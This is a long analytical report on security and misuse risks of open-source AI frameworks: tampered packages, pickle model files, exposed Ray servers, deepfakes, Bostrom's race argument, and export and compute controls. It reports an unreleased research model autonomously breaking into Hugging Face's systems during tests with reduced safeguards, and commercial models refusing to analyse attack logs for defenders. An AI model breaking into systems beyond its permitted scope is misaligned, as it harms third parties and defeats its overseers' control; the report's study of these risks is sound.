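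In these cases, attackers targeted the smaller packages around PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX and did not change the code of the frameworks themselves.

### Model files that run code

A downloaded model can also contain hidden code. For years PyTorch users mostly saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model in the computer's memory, and these can call almost any function available to Python. Normally they call functions that recreate the model's weights, but an attacker could make them call a function that copies the user's passwords. The instructions run when the user opens the file, before the model itself runs. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found files on Hugging Face that steal credentials in this way.

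In November 2022 PyTorch's developers added a restricted way of opening these files that permits only a short list of functions, and PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. The researcher Ji'an Zhou then showed that a malicious file could still run code, as Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* records. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) dates the public notice to 18 April 2025 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable. Version 2.6.0, which fixed the flaw, was already out, so people who kept PyTorch up to date were safe by the time they heard about it. The flaw could have affected a very large number of users. In early 2025 Hugging Face repositories containing pickle files received more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, though many of them also offered a safer copy.

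The restricted setting also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that would not open in this setting. Some libraries' developers responded by switching the protection off.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A file starts with a header of at most 100 megabytes that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. For a model with a weight of 2.92 and a bias of 0.96, the header would name the two numbers and the next eight bytes would hold them. A program opening the file only has to copy numbers into memory, so there is nothing for it to execute. Independent auditors have checked the format, but it can't protect a user whose copy of the loading software is malicious, or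 who opens the pickle file that many publishers keep next to the Safetensors version.

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories. The second figure is lower partly because *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier study included old ones. Most new models use safer formats, but the old files are still available, and one recent OpenAI model in pickle format had 7.2 million downloads a month.

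On 8 April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced that it was taking over Safetensors. Hugging Face handed the name, the code repository and formal control to the Linux Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation's parent, while the project's two core maintainers kept running it day to day. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), they are working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch can save models in the format. If PyTorch did this by default, beginners would avoid pickle without needing to know about it.

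### Servers left open to the internet

Companies can also expose themselves by how they set up free software. Ray spreads heavy computing work over many machines, so an intruder may be able to use many expensive chips. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray servers for seven months and that thousands of servers open to the internet had been affected. Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* lists altered models, stolen data and stolen computing time among the damage.

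Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, denied that there was a flaw and said users were responsible for protecting their own servers. Because of this dispute, users had no fix to install and ordinary security scans did not flag the problem, according to VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on Ray framework*. Anyscale later released a tool for companies to check whether outsiders can reach their servers.

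The number of exposed servers grew from a few thousand to more than 230,000, according to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0*, about a new wave of attacks in 2025. Attackers did not get into all of them, and Oligo sells protection for such systems, but the growth suggests that Anyscale's advice didn't reach many of Ray's new users.

In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a different flaw in Ray, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*). Nobody disputed this flaw, and version 2.52.0 fixes it. But a company may not know it has Ray, because the software is often included as a Python package inside an AI project (Field Effect, 2026, *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability*).

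### Do many eyes make code safer?

Supporters of open source often argue that public code is safer because many people can inspect it, so somebody will spot a flaw or a malicious change. PyTorch's loading flaw partly supports this argument, since an outside researcher tested a claim in the documentation and found it was wrong. After the March attack, LiteLLM's team compared its earlier releases with the public source code to show that they were clean, and anyone could repeat the check.

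But the argument assumes that people inspect the code they actually run. In March, the attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI and LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* warns that a package can differ from its source code in this way. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in October the attacker changed the release process from one engineer's account and approved the release from another's, so a second approval gave no protection either.

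Paid professionals do much of the work of inspecting shared code. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and depends on outside researchers to scan them. Alpha-Omega, an outside programme, funds the posts of Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, two of the people who handle PyPI's security. Three security companies caught the tampered Microsoft package, and such companies gain publicity and customers from what they find. Paid engineers at several large companies work on PyTorch, whereas Safetensors has two core maintainers. Closer inspection of PyTorch does little to protect the small packages it depends on indirectly.

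Closed software would not necessarily be safer. Attackers could also steal its makers' publishing keys, and outsiders couldn't compare a tampered version with the source code.

The speed of updates matters as much as inspection. People who update automatically get fixes quickly, but they get malware just as quickly. Others may have to wait a long time for a fix. For example, Debian's long-term support team issued a notice about PyTorch's loading flaw in December 2025, more than seven months after the flaw became public.

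PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that tells the installer to ignore any version less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks, because the tampered versions were gone within three hours. It might not have protected everyone from the fake torchtriton, which was available for up to five days. Cooldowns work partly because other people install new versions right away and report problems. Thirteen users reported the malware in March, and if everyone had been waiting, its discovery would have depended entirely on researchers scanning new packages.

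### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI models can now find serious flaws in well-tested code that anyone can read. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding security flaws, had found one in SQLite. SQLite is a free database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers, and its code has been public since its first release in 2000.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it appeared in an official release, so ordinary users were never at risk. An attacker can use the same kind of tool to search for flaws in versions that people already run, and those users stay at risk until they install a fix.

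LiteLLM users in October were better off staying on the old version, but people running a version with a known flaw need the fix immediately. A cooldown on every new release would protect people from tampered ones but delay urgent fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that lets security fixes through at once.

A known flaw in PyTorch would probably be less urgent for most users than one in an exposed Ray server. The server takes requests from strangers, as a website does, while a training system normally doesn't, so the server's owner has less time to install a fix.

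AI also helps attackers write malicious packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blames a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source software and says generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. Coding agents are also targets because they often have access to a developer's accounts. The malware in the October version of LiteLLM searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor.

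Defenders can run the same AI models on their code before they publish it, so the advantage may go to projects with enough staff to act on the results. Checking warnings takes time, even when producing them takes little effort. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the conventional scanner that Hugging Face uses for pickle files, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. A company can assign engineers to check such warnings, but a volunteer who maintains a small package may stop reading them.

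### What European law will require

Apache and BSD licences give users no warranty, so a project that neglects security doesn't break its own licence. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act adds a legal duty for "open-source software stewards", organizations that support free software over a long period without selling it themselves. The European Commission explains that the Act doesn't cover programmers who contribute code to somebody else's project, and that free software doesn't count as a commercial activity if its makers don't earn money from it.

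The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to adopt a cybersecurity policy and document it so that others can verify it. The policy must promote secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities, and encourage developers to report them voluntarily. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, some parts of the Act have applied since September 2026, and it takes full effect in December 2027. The requirement for stewards to have a policy starts in December 2027.

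The Linux Foundation, which hosts PyTorch, Ray and Safetensors, looks like a steward. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, cautions that the role is newly defined and that many questions about its responsibilities remain open. LiteLLM's developers have paying business customers, so they would probably face the stricter rules for companies that sell software.

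## Does free access make AI more dangerous?

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws, which developers can correct once they know about them. Misuse differs because the software works as intended and the harm comes from how someone uses it.

Free frameworks could increase misuse now by helping people build harmful tools with existing methods. They could also increase future misuse by letting many groups train dangerous models sooner. There is much better evidence about present misuse.

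### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image-generating models. Nearly all were copies of a general image model, adapted to produce pictures of one particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The researchers also labelled a sample of models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. The sample contained about 2,080 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that anyone depicted had consented.

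Making such a model takes little work because the user starts from a finished one. Most uploaders used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A hypothetical layer with a 4,000 × 4,000 grid of weights has 16 million of them. Its add-on could be two thin grids, 4,000 × 16 and 16 × 4,000, with 128,000 weights in total, less than 1% as many. According to the online guides the researchers found, about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer were enough.

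These counts don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual. Civitai prohibits sexual images of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid explicit labels. The counts also leave out models that people share privately.

### What one project's developers thought they could prevent

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people who developed, supported or used a free face-swapping program. The program grew out of code that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. The project's leaders opposed using it to make nonconsensual pornography and said so prominently on its page.

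They also believed they couldn't forbid it, because they had released the program under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use software for any purpose and requires people who distribute modified versions to do so on the same terms. One of the leaders who regretted this lack of control had helped choose the licence, but by then changing it would have required the agreement of many anonymous contributors.

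The leaders had discussed a filter that would block pornographic images and a watermark that would identify every video as fake. Many interviewees saw no point in either, because anyone could remove them from the source code. One leader thought a filter would make things worse because users would move to a fork, a separately run copy of the project, which would have neither the filter nor the moderators who enforced the rules.

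The leaders could still refuse to help users make pornography, and they banned people from the project's forum and chat server for asking how. But one leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography, and he used those reports to fix the bugs anyway because he wanted the software to improve.

Another participant thought a filter would help, since people who want to make abusive pornography mostly care about the result and don't know how to change the code. The Civitai figures give his view some support. About 2,800 people had uploaded all the celebrity models there, and each model had been downloaded more than 400 times on average, so most users seem to depend on the work of a much smaller group. But once a skilled user publishes a copy without the filter, unskilled users can use that copy instead.

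Websites had more influence over the project than its licence did. Google had removed it from search results and GitHub had put it behind a login page. Its leaders wrote their public statement and adopted a code of conduct partly in response. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that in 2019 GitHub quickly removed DeepNude, a program that produced fake nude images of women, but left up a general face-swapping project. Hawkins and colleagues found 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, whose rules explicitly prohibit depicting people without their consent. The two sites also attract different users, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

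Widder and colleagues chose this project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics, so other deepfake developers may be less scrupulous. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the developers of DeepFaceLab, the most popular deepfake program on GitHub, also built a pornography site to encourage people to use the program.

### What did the framework add?

Several people in the face-swapping project argued that deepfakes would exist without them because other programs did the same job. Their argument is about marginal contribution, meaning what a release adds to what people could already do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that this is the right way to judge the risk of releasing AI openly.

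Making a deepfake requires a method, a framework, a trained model's weights, a suitable computer, and either an easy application or the skill to manage without one. Published papers describe the methods. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* identifies models, easy-to-use software and deepfake services as central to the supply of fake intimate images. *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023) notes that many tools ran only on Windows, needed a graphics chip such as Nvidia's and involved downloads of several gigabytes. For a beginner, those obstacles matter more than access to PyTorch.

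The timing also suggests that weights mattered more than frameworks. The number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the weights of its image model Flux. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons on the site depicted real people. Better guides and ways to adapt models with less computing power may also have contributed, but the main frameworks had already been free for years when the jump came, so their release can't explain it.

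An invented example shows how to apply the test. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a deepfake and 400 of them succeed with everything that is freely available today. The table gives the number who would succeed if one thing were missing:

| What is missing | People who succeed | Fall from 400 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch only | 390 | 10 |
| All free frameworks | 150 | 250 |
| Ready-made applications | 60 | 340 |
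| Released weights | 5 | 395 |

Removing PyTorch alone makes little difference because the developers of the models and applications would have used TensorFlow or JAX, but without any free framework they would have had to write their own software, which makes a big difference. Because most people need several of these things at once, the falls add up to far more than 400, and nobody can divide the responsibility into neat shares.

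The result therefore depends on what would have been available without the release. TensorFlow added little to what Theano, Caffe and Torch already offered, and PyTorch added little to what TensorFlow offered. If people compare each release only with earlier ones, they can conclude that no framework mattered, even though together the frameworks made machine learning much easier.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the gradual buildup of risk across successive models a "boiling frog" scenario. If each new model is 5% riskier than the last, the risk roughly doubles after 15 releases (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1), although no single increase looks alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that developers shouldn't justify an open-weight model by comparing it only with earlier ones. The safety report's remedy is to decide how much total risk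 is acceptable before making any comparison. It also notes that better defenses could keep the added risk low as models improve.

OpenAI faced this question before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b, so its release seemed to add little. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that it could add new biological capabilities.

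*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for a framework used in a harmful task. The nearest experiment is the water pump contest, in which teams did much worse without free libraries. But the teams had only two days and a harmless task, whereas a determined criminal group would have longer to find or write a substitute.

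### Why a framework can't be free for good uses only

The developers of a deepfake program can include a filter because they know the program processes pictures of people, but a framework's developers don't know what the numbers in a user's program stand for. In the first worked example, the training step that lowered a weight from 3 to 2.92 would be the same calculation whether the target was the width of a tumor in a scan or the brightness of a pixel in a forged photograph.

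Removing features wouldn't help much either. A model that produces fake faces and a model that detects them both rely on matrix multiplication and automatic differentiation, so removing the parts that forgers need would make a framework useless to everyone else.

Developers of more specific software have more choice. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that nobody was calling for companies to publish the code for autonomous weapons. Basic AI research is different because it aims at methods that work for many tasks. GitHub could remove DeepNude without affecting medical research, but removing PyTorch would affect it.

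Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm from how developers build software and harm from how people use it. As with security flaws, public code makes the first kind easier to find. One participant remembered a closed face-swapping program whose developer had secretly made it mine cryptocurrency on users' computers. But reading a free program's code doesn't show how people use it. A company that sells software has more control over its use because it can refuse customers, as Google did when it decided not to renew a contract to supply the US military with image-recognition software for drones.

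### Bostrom's argument about a race

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was less worried about deepfakes than about AI systems at least as capable as people. He distinguished several kinds of openness, since a laboratory can separately choose whether to publish its source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, goals, and what its systems can do. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good and sharing goals was generally good, but that code and scientific results were harder to judge.

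In the short term, publishing code lets more people use existing methods at little extra cost. Bostrom expected this effect to be mostly beneficial, but small because so much was already public. The effect over several years is less certain. If a law or custom forced companies to publish everything, they might invest less in research because competitors could copy the results. A company that chooses to publish more, as Google did with TensorFlow, probably speeds up progress a little.

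His main concern is the final stage of a race to build very advanced AI. If every laboratory has the same code and methods, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. Suppose the leader has a finished system but needs six more months to make it safe. A nine-month lead would give it enough time, but with a three-month lead it would be overtaken halfway through. The same problem arises if the safe version runs much more slowly. Having many competitors close behind also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

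Shared research also affects who is likely to build advanced AI first. In a simplified model that Bostrom sketches in a footnote, researchers come up with key ideas at random, and a group needs several of them to succeed. If a lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea within a certain time, ten researchers working together have a 63% chance, or 6.6 times as much. If both the team and the individual work in secret and need three ideas, the team is 6.6³, or about 290, times as likely to find them all. If two of the ideas are public, the team is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore helps small groups when the obstacle is ideas, but it gives rich companies and governments more influence when the obstacle is computing power.

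Bostrom argues that this might not apply to early releases. If advanced AI is still far off, research that could be published today will probably have spread by the time it arrives, even if its developers keep it secret now. A laboratory could be open at first and become secretive later. He adds that a laboratory that is free to do this can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

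Events since 2016 fit this pattern. Every serious laboratory has the same frameworks, but the leaders keep their newer methods private. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published GPT-2's design and training methods in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

The gap is nevertheless small. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Its 2025 estimate was six to ten months. The gap is now about as long as the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. But this gap is between open-weight and closed models, not between the leading laboratory and its closest competitor, and free frameworks account for only part of it.

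### Who gets a dangerous capability first?

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe an access effect, in which more people can afford to reach a given standard, and a performance effect, in which everyone, including the richest laboratories, can train a better model with the same money.

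Suppose, for illustration, that a model with some dangerous capability needs $100 million of computing power today, that the compute needed for the same result falls sixfold a year, and that the price of compute doesn't change. A group with $1 million can afford the model once the cost has fallen by a factor of 100, which takes ln(100) ÷ ln(6), or about 2.6 years. If somebody releases a free tool that uses chips twice as efficiently, halving the cost once, the remaining fall is only a factor of 50, which takes about 2.2 years. The tool brings the date forward by ln(2) ÷ ln(6) of a year, or about 4.6 months.

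| Years from now | Cost without the tool | Cost with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $50 million |
| 1 | $16.7 million | $8.3 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million | $1.4 million |
| 2.2 | $2 million | $1 million |
| 2.6 | $1 million | $0.5 million |

The tool matters more if costs fall more slowly. In figures cited by Pilz and colleagues, the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, and computing power per dollar doubled every two years. Together these cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, the group would wait about 3.6 years, and the tool would save it six and a half months.

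In the main example, a laboratory that keeps spending $100 million has the equivalent of 100 times its starting compute after 2.6 years. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will probably discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives them and governments time to prepare before others catch up.

Whether a free tool shortens this warning period depends on what software the leader already had. If the tool is new to everyone and arrives before the leader has the capability, both the leader and the small group reach it 4.6 months earlier, and the gap between them stays at 2.6 years. If the leader already had equally good private software, the release helps only the followers, and the warning period shrinks by 4.6 months. TensorFlow was closer to the second case, since Google had used its own systems for years, but other large companies could also write their own.

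An incident in July 2026 fits the prediction that leading laboratories encounter dangerous capabilities first. Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Commey recounts that OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own internal security tests, run with reduced safeguards, and later identified an unreleased research model as the main cause. No outsider had built that model with a free framework. The incident also shows that a laboratory can reach a capability first and still fail to control it.

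The prediction has exceptions. Some dangerous tools may need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3, and a similar model could help someone design a biological weapon. A laboratory can also miss a dangerous capability until after a model is in wide use. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use it without waiting 2.6 years for the cost of training to fall.

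Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading AI developers could use their better models for defense, for example to find security flaws before attackers do. This works only where defense is reasonably easy. They doubt that even a very good protein model would quickly produce a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker one.

### Free tools and safety research

AI safety researchers also use free frameworks. Some use PyTorch to study how a trained model reaches its answers. They record the numbers that pass between its layers, change some of them and see how the output changes. Without a shared framework, each team would need its own software, and checking another team's results would be harder.

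Bostrom thinks outsiders could contribute more to AI safety than to performance. A laboratory gets regular evidence of how capable its system is but can more easily fool itself about how safe it is, so outside criticism is especially useful for safety. Safety also benefits everyone, which gives charities and public bodies a reason to fund it. The 2017 journal version of his paper recommends that projects let outsiders contribute to their safety work and supervise their plans and goals, without requiring them to publish everything. Outsiders may also work on making AI more powerful, which could cancel some of the benefit.

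To check a finished model, researchers need its weights or special access from the developer, as well as a framework. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that open weights let auditors and regulators look for hidden failures before companies rely on a model, and that a hospital or small business can adapt an open model without sending private data to the developer. Developers had already shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which shows a lot of experimentation but not how many versions had been tested for safety.

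The article is more concerned about the power of a few companies. If only closed models are good enough for important work, everyone else has to rent them on the owners' terms. The article accepts that governments should restrict software with no plausible legal use and could require outside testing before a powerful model is released, but it opposes restrictions based on speculative risks. It said in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only "negligible advantages". That claim is hard to maintain for computer security after the intrusion into Hugging Face, although the model involved was closed.

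Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will control advanced AI. But he argues that if some future technology makes attack much easier than defense, safety may depend on cooperation among everyone who has it, which gets harder as their number grows. He also doubts that many competing AI systems would restrain one another, because laboratories that share code may build systems with the same faults.

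### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

After the intrusion, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but they refused to process the real attack commands, apparently because their safeguards treated them as an attack. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the evidence private. Commey cautions that this is one case and doesn't show how often providers' safeguards obstruct defenders.

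Commey models whom a developer delays by withholding a dangerous technology. Skilled attackers such as government agencies may steal it, copy it or buy something similar, while defenders such as a small hospital's security staff can't. In the baseline version, finding a substitute takes skilled attackers 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, the chance of still not having a substitute is 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Releasing the technology immediately would therefore make more difference to the defenders.

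Opportunistic attackers change the result because they have little money or skill and almost no chance of finding a substitute. A release could raise their chance of having the technology by nearly 100 percentage points. Whether the release does more good than harm then depends on how much damage they do and how quickly defenders use the technology.

Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions to compare four policies for releasing a model:

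| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then everyone | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access was best almost as often as open weights with safeguards. Commey also lists several important inputs that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute.

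Releasing a framework probably favors attackers less than releasing a trained model does. Opportunistic attackers gain the most from released weights because they can't train a model themselves. For the same reason, they get very little from PyTorch unless somebody else uses it to build a model or application for them. Skilled attackers can use PyTorch directly, but they could also use another framework or write the parts they need. University researchers and small security teams have fewer alternatives, so withholding a framework would probably hurt them more than it would hurt a government agency.

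## Can access to frameworks be restricted, and would that help?

Restricting a framework would burden ordinary researchers, but it might still be worthwhile if it kept the software from dangerous users. Developers can withhold software or attach conditions to it, and governments can control exports or regulate the products people build with it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that lawmakers should consider separately how open each part of an AI system is, because publishing code, weights or data affects innovation, security and accountability in different ways. Most existing and proposed government rules already treat frameworks separately from models, mainly by not covering frameworks.

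### Holding software back

A program is easiest to restrict before anyone outside the company has it. Google kept DistBelief private for years, and leading laboratories still keep much of their training software to themselves. This works until someone else writes an equivalent. OpenAI kept the software that trained GPT-3 private in 2020, and the next year Nvidia, which profits when more people train large models, published tools for training models of that size.

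Companies can no longer restrict access to PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, because users already have copies and the right to pass them on. A company could still withhold its next improvement, such as a faster kernel, but competitors would keep using the version they have and miss only what that improvement adds.

A developer can also release in stages, as OpenAI did by publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2. Staged release makes less sense for a framework, because the same code trains small and large models until a model no longer fits on one chip. The obvious part to hold back is the code that splits training across many chips. Google released that part of TensorFlow five months after the rest, although safety doesn't seem to have been the reason. Such a delay would achieve little today, because Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed also split training across chips and are freely available.

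### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer could publish a framework under a licence that forbids harmful uses, as several have done with models. BigScience released BLOOM under a licence that lists forbidden uses, and Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to its Llama models. None of the leading frameworks has such a clause, and a framework with one would no longer count as open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which Foster quotes, requires that people can use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". Its older definition for software also rules out limits on fields of use.

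If the PyTorch Foundation added a license clause against making sexual images of people without their consent, it would apply only to new versions, so anyone who objected could keep using the last unrestricted version or switch to a fork of it. To enforce the clause, the foundation would have to find out who made an image and with what software, which the image itself doesn't show, then sue in a country whose courts would take the case. A company with a legal department would probably obey. The anonymous people behind many deepfakes would have little reason to, since the laws many countries already have against making such images haven't stopped them.

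### What American export rules leave out

Export law is a stronger tool, but the American rules don't apply to most software that is already public. The Export Administration Regulations exclude unclassified "published" software, with two exceptions (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*, as of August 2026). Software counts as published if it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (BIS, *§ 734.7 Published*). PyTorch meets this test because its licence lets anyone pass the code on. A framework whose licence limited who could receive copies might fail it and come under the export rules.

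The government can already regulate some public software under two exceptions. One covers certain encryption software, and the other covers files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make gun parts. Officials could try to write a third for software that trains AI models.

The history of export controls on encryption is discouraging, though. In the 1990s the US government required export licences for strong encryption software. PGP, a free encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, spread abroad anyway, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the requirements. A ban on exporting PyTorch would start from a worse position, since companies and universities worldwide already have the code.

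A government has more control over a model that runs on its owner's computers than over an open-source framework. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the restrictions were later lifted, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Anthropic could change who had access because every request goes through a service it controls. PyTorch runs on the user's own machine, so its developers can't cut off access this way.

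### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the licence requirement would cover the weights of the most advanced models, and also their source code, their design and techniques for speeding up training. A model would need to pass only one of three tests:

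| Test in the draft | Chinese models that had passed it by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 training operations | None among released models (the largest runs used about 2 × 10^25) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024 |
| Among the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or another measure | Depends on who does the ranking |

The parameter test will soon cover more models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

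The categories the commerce ministry named are large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing, and do not include general frameworks. A ministry spokesperson also said the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreigners could therefore keep using the published versions of MindSpore and PaddlePaddle.

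New code is a harder case. If a Chinese laboratory wrote private training software for a 3-trillion-parameter model and then wanted to publish it, doing so might count as an export. The ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let developers proceed once registered. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on this promise until the final rules are in force. The public consultation ran until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

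A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. ChinaTalk also points out that companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the final rules arrive, since the controls wouldn't cover what is already public. Such releases could speed up the spread of technology for a few months, even though the rule is meant to slow it.

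### European law and the bills in Congress

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on those who sell or use AI systems. If a company uses PyTorch to build a product that helps doctors read scans, and the product counts as high-risk, the company must test and document it and make sure that people can oversee it. Under Article 25 of the 2024 text, the company also needs written agreements with its suppliers about the information and help they will provide. The article exempts suppliers who offer tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, so the PyTorch Foundation doesn't have to sign such an agreement. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, which have their own rules. The Cyber Resilience Act will place more duties on the foundation, but only on security.

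Three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026 also focus on powerful models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the discussion draft would make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. These duties would apply to Google and Meta as model developers, but not to a foundation that only maintains a framework.

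### Why many writers would rather control chips

Many writers on AI policy want governments to control computing power, because chips are physical objects. A laboratory that buys 1,000 chips leaves fewer for everyone else, whereas a laboratory that downloads PyTorch leaves as many copies as before. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make chips easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. A framework has none of them:

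| Property | Advanced AI chips | A free framework |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Thousands of chips need a large building and a lot of power | A download leaves little trace |
| Excludable | A seller can refuse a customer | Anyone with a copy can make another |
| Quantifiable | Officials can count chips and operations | The number of copies has little to do with what people train |
| Concentrated supply | A few companies design and make them | Thousands of people can supply the code |

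A large training run is hard to hide because it needs so much hardware and electricity. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would take one chip about 3,200 years, or 10,000 chips about 116 days. If each chip uses a kilowatt, 10,000 of them need 10 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is about as much as 8,000 American homes use.

Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to use these properties. Cloud companies could report customers who use very large amounts of computing power, governments could keep an international register of chips, and risky training runs could require approval from several parties. The authors disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable. They warn that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

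American limits on chip sales to China are the largest test of this approach. The biggest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of the 10^26 operations in the draft's first test, and ChinaTalk describes China as short of compute. But the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones. The limits seem to have restricted the size of training runs more than model quality, though Chinese companies might have built better models with more chips.

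### Falling compute needs

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that policies based on compute will weaken as developers learn to do more with less. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a language model of a given quality halves every 8.4 months. If that continued and chips got no faster, the 10,000-chip run would shrink quickly:

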